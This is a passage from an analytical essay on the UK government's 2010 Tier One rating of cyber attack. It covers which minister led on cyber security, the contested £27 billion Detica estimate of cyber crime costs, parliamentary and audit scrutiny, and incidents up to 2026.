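Other ministers took up the subject after the decision. Nick Harvey, the Liberal Democrat armed forces minister, gave a speech on it at the Chatham House think tank that November. In *Meeting the Cyber Challenge*, Harvey (2010) welcomed a report that he thought brought the debate "out of the technical realm and into the political".

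### Whether Britain had a cyber minister

Ciaran Martin wrote in *Six security tests for the new cyber strategy* (2021) that there had "never been a lead minister for cyber security, nor a particular need for one". He had set up and run the National Cyber Security Centre, the part of GCHQ that has advised the public and businesses since 2016.

The SDSR contradicts him on the title. Its list of lead ministers for each priority area names the "Security Minister, Home Office", who was Neville-Jones, for cyber security. Maude later called her the country's "previous Cyber Security Minister". Lead ministers were to coordinate the work of every department with a stake in their subject and answer to the NSC for it. Neville-Jones was also the lead minister for civil emergencies.

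But Martin has a point if he meant a minister with authority over the whole subject. Neville-Jones could not give orders to GCHQ or the Ministry of Defence, and the senior official who supported her on cyber security worked in the Cabinet Office. Hannigan described an internal debate, which still resurfaces, over whether a cyber minister would be useful. In his experience, ministers with this kind of title tended to be junior and had little power over their own departments, let alone others. He thought Parliament needed a minister to answer its questions, but that only someone as senior as Hague could make departments work together.

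Neville-Jones's policy group had seen the same difficulty. In its 2006 interim report, it proposed giving the Home Office a second minister of Cabinet rank, with special responsibility for security. In 2010 she received a seat on the NSC but not Cabinet rank. In August 2011, three months after she left, the House of Commons Defence Committee recommended a national security minister outside the Home Office, who would sit on the NSC and serve as National Security Adviser.

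### Her departure and the missing record

Neville-Jones's resignation on 9 May 2011 raised questions about how much influence she had. According to IFSEC Insider, Cameron had apparently known of her plans since earlier in the year, and she thought the local elections were a suitable time to go. The Register mentioned media reports of a difficult relationship with Theresa May, or of frustration that others were taking key decisions over her head. Government spokesmen told the BBC that her reasons were personal, not political. If the reports were true, they would weaken the case that she was powerful in the Home Office. They would be weaker evidence about her influence on cyber security, because the Cabinet Office did most of that work and The Register mentioned no dispute over it.

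After she left, the government split responsibility for cyber issues between ministers. Maude took over cyber security at the Cabinet Office, and by November James Brokenshire was minister for cyber crime, according to the UK government's *Government publishes Cyber Security Strategy*. As Cameron's special representative to business on cyber security, Neville-Jones could pursue the partnership with companies that she had called for in the Lords, but she no longer had the security minister's seat on the NSC.

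She also left just as the spending began. Three weeks later, Maude announced that the programme had "gone live" after a year of preparation. Ministers explained how they would spend the money in a new cyber security strategy, which they had promised for the spring of 2011 but did not publish until November. She may well have shaped the preparations, but other ministers were in charge for almost all of the programme's four years.

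The NSC's minutes from the summer and autumn of 2010 would show when ministers put cyber attack in Tier One. They might not show who argued for it, because British Cabinet minutes usually record the points made without naming the speakers. The drafts would be more useful, because they could show whether officials had cyber attack in the top tier before ministers met. If they did, most of the credit for the rating would belong to them and to GCHQ. If ministers moved it up, the next question would be which of them asked for the change. Letters between ministers and the Treasury would show who requested the £650 million, and perhaps why Hague had spoken of £500 million.

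Memoirs by people who attended the meetings could also help, particularly if they describe the argument over money, although memoirists may overstate their own parts. The government normally transfers its papers to the National Archives after 20 years, around 2030 for these, but it can hold back any it considers too sensitive.

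## Whether the evidence supported a Tier One rating

Under the government's method, a risk generally became a high priority by scoring high for both likelihood and impact. Supporters of the cyber rating had good evidence on likelihood. Attackers were sending malicious emails to government networks every day, and Brecknell noted the SDSR's statement that 51 per cent of all malicious software ever identified had turned up in 2009. Supporters could add that Britain relied more on its networks each year and had only just begun to organise their defence.

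Sceptics could accept all of this and still doubt that it was good evidence of harm. The 51 per cent figure is based on a count of programs, and a criminal can release thousands of slightly different versions of the same program.

### Crime and catastrophe in one entry

Brecknell reported that Steve Marsh, the deputy director of OCSIA, told the Commons Science and Technology Committee in November 2010 that the government was mainly concerned about cyber crime and espionage, particularly economic espionage. Marsh accepted that there was also a risk of high-impact, low-likelihood attacks like Stuxnet and that the government should address it, but he added that "we need to keep them in proportion".

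Marsh helped to run the unit responsible for cyber policy, so he was well placed to know what worried officials. His account differs from the impression the ranking gave. The trade publication StrategicRISK summarised the ranking under the headline *The National Security Review says terrorism and cyber war are top priorities*, although the cyber entry covered large-scale crime as well as attacks by states.

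If the NSC had ranked state cyber attack and large-scale cyber crime separately, it might have put neither in Tier One. A rare, disabling cyber attack by a state would have been much like a chemical or nuclear attack by a state, which ministers put in Tier Two. Large-scale cyber crime would have been much like organised crime, which was also in Tier Two. The combined risk could have been rated high for likelihood because of crime and high for impact because of state attack. Without the scores, nobody outside the government can tell whether this happened.

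The grouping is defensible because criminals and states often use the same methods, and the same basic precautions stop many attacks by both. If the purpose of a ranking is to decide which capabilities to build, it makes sense to group risks that need the same capabilities. The terrorism entry was just as broad and covered everything from terrorism related to Northern Ireland to chemical and nuclear attacks, so ministers were not treating cyber attack as a special case. But the grouping makes the rating hard to test, because almost any cyber incident, from a bank fraud to a power cut, counts as evidence for it.

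If Marsh was right about the main concerns, the case for a high impact score depended largely on how much crime and espionage were costing the country.

### The £27 billion estimate

When Neville-Jones discussed the losses from cyber attacks in the Lords on 14 October 2010, she said, "We do not know the figures," according to Parallel Parliament. She said the estimates varied so widely that they showed how little anyone knew about the losses. She added that government agencies were getting a better idea of their own losses, but the country was still far from understanding the economic cost. On 2 November, two weeks after the government published the rating, officials were still studying past cases and trends to estimate the losses from stolen technology, according to her answers on Parallel Parliament.

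Ministers can rank a risk without knowing its exact cost, but they need to know roughly how large it is, and the published figures were little help with that. The NSS relied on the estimate of $1 trillion a year worldwide. Ed Amoroso of the American telecoms company AT&T had given the US Congress the same figure in 2009, but the Cabinet Office may have found it elsewhere. In April 2010 the consultancy PwC had put the cost to Britain alone at £10 billion a year, according to Brecknell, who thought the real figure was probably much higher.

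On 17 February 2011, OCSIA and Detica, a company that sold security technology and services, published a much larger estimate. The UK government's announcement, *Report released into the cost of cyber crime* (2011), put the cost to the British economy at £27 billion a year, with losses of £21 billion to businesses, £3.1 billion to citizens and £2.2 billion to the government. (These add up to £26.3 billion, probably because of rounding.) Neville-Jones called the work "an important example" of government and industry cooperating against online crime. Her published comment did not repeat or vouch for the £27 billion, but the announcement it accompanied presented the figure as fact.

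Detica's *The Cost of Cyber Crime* presented its results as a "credible, illustrative guide", not as accurate and robust estimates. It counted only crimes committed for financial gain, which excluded cyber terrorism and cyber warfare, and it left out what people and companies spent on protection. The two largest items were the theft of intellectual property, at £9.2 billion, and industrial espionage, such as finding out a rival's bid for a contract, at £7.6 billion. Together they made up about 60 per cent of the total estimated cost.

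The analysts calculated both items without a count of thefts. They estimated how much each industry was worth to the economy, then judged how profitable and feasible it would be to steal from it. They turned that judgement into a probability of theft, with separate values for the best, most likely and worst cases. Henry Harrison, Detica's technical director, said that the figure for intellectual property included the thieves' potential earnings and the resulting loss to British businesses.

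The probabilities largely determine the estimate, and Detica did not publish them. This was the main objection in *Why the Cabinet Office's £27bn cyber crime cost estimate is meaningless*, a post on Light Blue Touchpaper, the blog of security researchers at Cambridge. As a simplified example, suppose an industry has £50 billion a year at stake. If the analysts assume that thieves take 1 per cent of it, the loss is £500 million. If they assume 3 per cent, it is £1.5 billion. Readers cannot check the result unless they know which figure the analysts chose and why. The post also pointed out that Detica had conceded, on page 16, that nobody could yet measure with any confidence how much intellectual property criminals were stealing.

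The cost of a theft is hard to estimate even when someone has detected it. A company whose design is stolen still has the design. It loses money only if a competitor can use the copy to take its customers, and the competitor may lack the skills or factories to do so.

Peter Sommer, who taught information security at the London School of Economics, called it nonsense to pretend that the figures were reliable and regretted that the government had allied itself with "a grubby piece of puffery", according to Information Age's *Cost of cyber crime is not science fiction, says Detica*. Harrison replied that it was a "first effort", and that there was no point in calling something an economic problem without putting a number on it. Victims often failed to detect thefts or preferred not to discuss them, so he thought someone had to start with assumptions. He added that most of the organisations Detica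 had examined had an intruder in their systems. But organisations that call in a security company may already suspect an intruder, so they are a poor guide to the rest. Detica also had a commercial interest, and in April 2011 it launched a service to detect such intrusions.

Harrison's reply justifies making an estimate, but not announcing it without its caveats. Removing the two disputed items leaves about £10 billion, which matches PwC's figure, although the two firms may not have counted the same crimes.

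Later official work did not settle the matter. The National Audit Office, which audits government spending for Parliament, gave a range of £18 billion to £27 billion a year in *The UK cyber security strategy* (2013), with Detica's total as the upper end. Its *Progress of the 2016–2021 National Cyber Security Programme* (2019) said that the true overall cost of online fraud was unknown. The government has since added a note to its 2011 announcement directing readers to a more recent review of the evidence.

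The £27 billion estimate appeared four months after the rating, so it could not have been a published reason for it. The case for the spending did not depend on the estimate either. The National Cyber Security Programme cost about £160 million a year, so even if cyber crime cost only £10 billion a year, the programme would have paid for itself by preventing less than 2 per cent of the losses. This is a good argument for the spending but a weaker one for placing cyber attack above 11 other types of risk, since a cheap way to reduce a moderate risk can also be worth buying.

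### What Parliament could check

The committee that questioned Marsh was studying how the government used scientific advice in emergencies. Its four cases were cyber attack, swine flu, the volcanic ash cloud of April 2010, and space weather. It called Neville-Jones and David Willetts, the science minister, as witnesses for its last session, on 1 December 2010. That session covered issues common to all four cases, according to the UK Parliament's *MPs hear evidence on scientific advice and evidence in emergencies* (2010), so it was not a hearing on the Tier One rating.

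In March 2011, the committee said it was seriously concerned that the government's chief scientific adviser was too detached from the National Risk Assessment, the confidential exercise on domestic emergencies, according to the UK Parliament's *Committee publishes report on scientific advice and evidence in emergencies* (2011). It wanted officials to hold back the assessment until the adviser was satisfied with the science, and it wanted independent scientists to review it. In 2009, for example, officials had dropped the risk of a natural disaster disrupting aviation, despite warnings from earth scientists, and the volcanic ash cloud the next year cost the economy hundreds of millions of pounds.

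This criticism applies only indirectly to the cyber rating, which came from the NSRA. But officials had adapted the NSRA's method from the older exercise, so a weakness in how that exercise used experts may well have carried over. The MPs did not dispute that cyber attacks were a national security risk, but they worried that the need for security clearance would deter academics from advising the government. The dispute over Detica's figures suggests they were right to worry, since academics found the flaws after publication.

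The MPs also criticised the use of a "reasonable worst case", because people take it to mean something likely to happen. During the swine flu pandemic, newspapers had sensationalised the projected deaths. The committee wanted the government to emphasise the most probable outcome more. The NSS gave the public neither a worst case nor a probable one for cyber attack.

A year later the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy, made up of MPs and peers, tried to examine the NSRA itself. The government would not provide all the information the committee asked for, so the committee could not assure Parliament that the assessment was adequate. "We need this information if we are to do our job properly," its members wrote (UK Parliament, *Joint Committee publishes review of the National Security Strategy 2010*, 2012). They also found no evidence that the NSS had influenced any decision since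 the SDSR. In July 2012 they welcomed a promise of more information but complained that ministers had not engaged with their arguments (UK Parliament, *Government has failed to engage with arguments, says Committee*, 2012).

Publishing the scores could have been risky, since a detailed worst-case scenario could show an attacker what to target. That is a weaker reason for withholding them from a parliamentary committee. The government may have had excellent classified evidence for a high impact score, but GCHQ probably supplied much of it and stood to gain from a high rating, so an outside check would have been particularly useful.

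Blagden (2018), in *The flawed promise of national security risk assessment*, thought it valuable to weigh how severe a risk is against how likely it is. But he identified nine limitations of the method and concluded that the NSRA would remain flawed until the government dealt with them.

### The 2015 rating and the auditors

The government kept cyber attack in Tier One when it revised the strategy in 2015. By 2016 it had extended the first National Cyber Security Programme by a year and raised its budget to £860 million. That year it published a new cyber security strategy supported by £1.9 billion, of which £1.3 billion was for a second programme to run until 2021.

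Ministers' decision to repeat the rating only modestly supports the original one, because they used the same kind of assessment and the agencies advising them had grown with the first programme. Still, a Conservative government with five more years of intelligence saw no reason to lower the rating.

The National Audit Office's *Update on the National Cyber Security Programme* (2014) was fairly positive about the first programme, reporting strong financial management and good progress overall. The auditors also surveyed 34 people and organisations involved, who gave the highest marks to the government's understanding of the most sophisticated threats and the lowest to its promotion of exports, one of the economic benefits ministers had hoped for. The programme had little effect on small and medium-sized businesses. The Cabinet Office also could not show a clear link between the many things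 it had paid for and the benefits, though the auditors acknowledged that a country's safety online is hard to measure.

In 2019 the National Audit Office reported the government's own view that the first programme had brought substantial improvements but had not achieved the scale and pace needed to stay ahead of the threat. One reason was that it had relied on market forces to make companies protect themselves. Neville-Jones had preferred partnership to compulsion in 2010, so this counts against part of her approach, though not against her view that the threat was serious.

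The second programme began with little evidence of what had worked in the first. The Cabinet Office did not write an overall business case for it, so there was no way to assess how much money it needed. Terrorism and cyber attack were both Tier One risks, but ministers put terrorism first when money was short. The Treasury lent £100 million of the programme's funds to counter-terrorism and permanently moved another £69 million to other security work, which together made up 37 per cent of the funding planned for the first two years.

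Because of these failings, ten years of spending produced less evidence than it should have about how large the danger was. In 2019 the Cabinet Office was still not measuring a third of the 326 indicators it had chosen to track progress. The rating may still have been right, since the government could have responded badly to a real danger.

### The ranking today

The government no longer publicly rates cyber attack as a top-tier risk. In July 2025 Baroness Jones of Whitchurch, answering for the government in the Lords, said that the government kept cyber risks to its own systems under review through the classified National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA) and its public version, the National Risk Register (Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2025)). The register does not sort risks into three tiers, though ministers may still do so in private.

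Officials still treat the risk as serious. In April 2026 Michael Brunton-Spall, the government's deputy chief information security officer, told a parliamentary committee that the public sector faced "critically high" risks, according to the UK Parliament transcript. He blamed a growing threat and extremely low resilience. A year earlier, the Public Accounts Committee had concluded that departments had underestimated the threat from hostile states and criminals (Dunton, 2025: *Departments have underestimated threat posed by cyberattacks, MPs warn*). The Tier One rating had evidently not been enough to make departments protect themselves.

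### Attacks since 2010

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) dealt with a record 204 "nationally significant" incidents in the year to August 2025, up from 89 the year before, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK* (2025). Of these, 18 were "highly significant", meaning they could have seriously affected essential services, according to National Technology News' *‘Highly significant’ cyber-attacks rise by almost 50%, warns NCSC*.

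The centre's total caseload has hardly changed, while the number of cases it considers serious has risen sharply. It handled 429 incidents in that year. According to the National Audit Office, it had handled more than 1,100 between October 2016 and early 2019, which is at least 450 a year. Attacks may have become more damaging, or the centre may have become more selective about which cases it takes on.

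More recent figures also suggest an increase, though they are not measures of the same thing. In the 12 months to May 2026, the NCSC managed more than 200 incidents that affected critical infrastructure and the organisations supporting it. It linked about three-quarters of them to hostile states, according to Telecompaper's *NCSC warns hostile states are increasing attacks on critical infrastructure*. Companies and public bodies reported 1,371 cyber incidents to the data protection regulator between July and September 2026, a quarterly record, according to Alexander Martin's *Record number of cyber incidents reported to UK privacy regulator* (2026).

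That November the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of an unprecedented rise in cyberattacks in the coming months, because artificial intelligence was making it much easier to find and exploit old weaknesses. Alexander Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had not yet seen attackers exploit more of these weaknesses.

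These figures are good evidence that the threat is serious now, but much weaker evidence about the decision in 2010, because ministers could use only what they knew then. The Tier One rating also covered only the next five years. The best-known test in that period was the London Olympics in 2012. Attackers targeted the supporting computer systems every day, but security measures prevented any disruption, according to the National Audit Office. That outcome could mean that preparation worked or that the attacks were weak.

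The WannaCry ransomware attack of 2017, two years after the period ended, best fits the fears of 2010. It affected more than a third of National Health Service trusts in England and led hospitals to cancel an estimated 19,000 appointments. It showed that malicious software could disrupt an essential service in Britain, a point for which the NSS had relied mainly on Stuxnet. This does not mean that such an attack had been likely before 2015, but the assessors had also looked 20 years ahead, and their concern about disruption was well founded on that timescale.

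Later attacks also support the decision to include crime, because an entry limited to hostile states would not have covered them. Ciaran Martin, the former head of the NCSC, told a parliamentary committee that the attacks on Marks & Spencer and the Co-op were potentially the work of English-speaking criminals whom the police could arrest.
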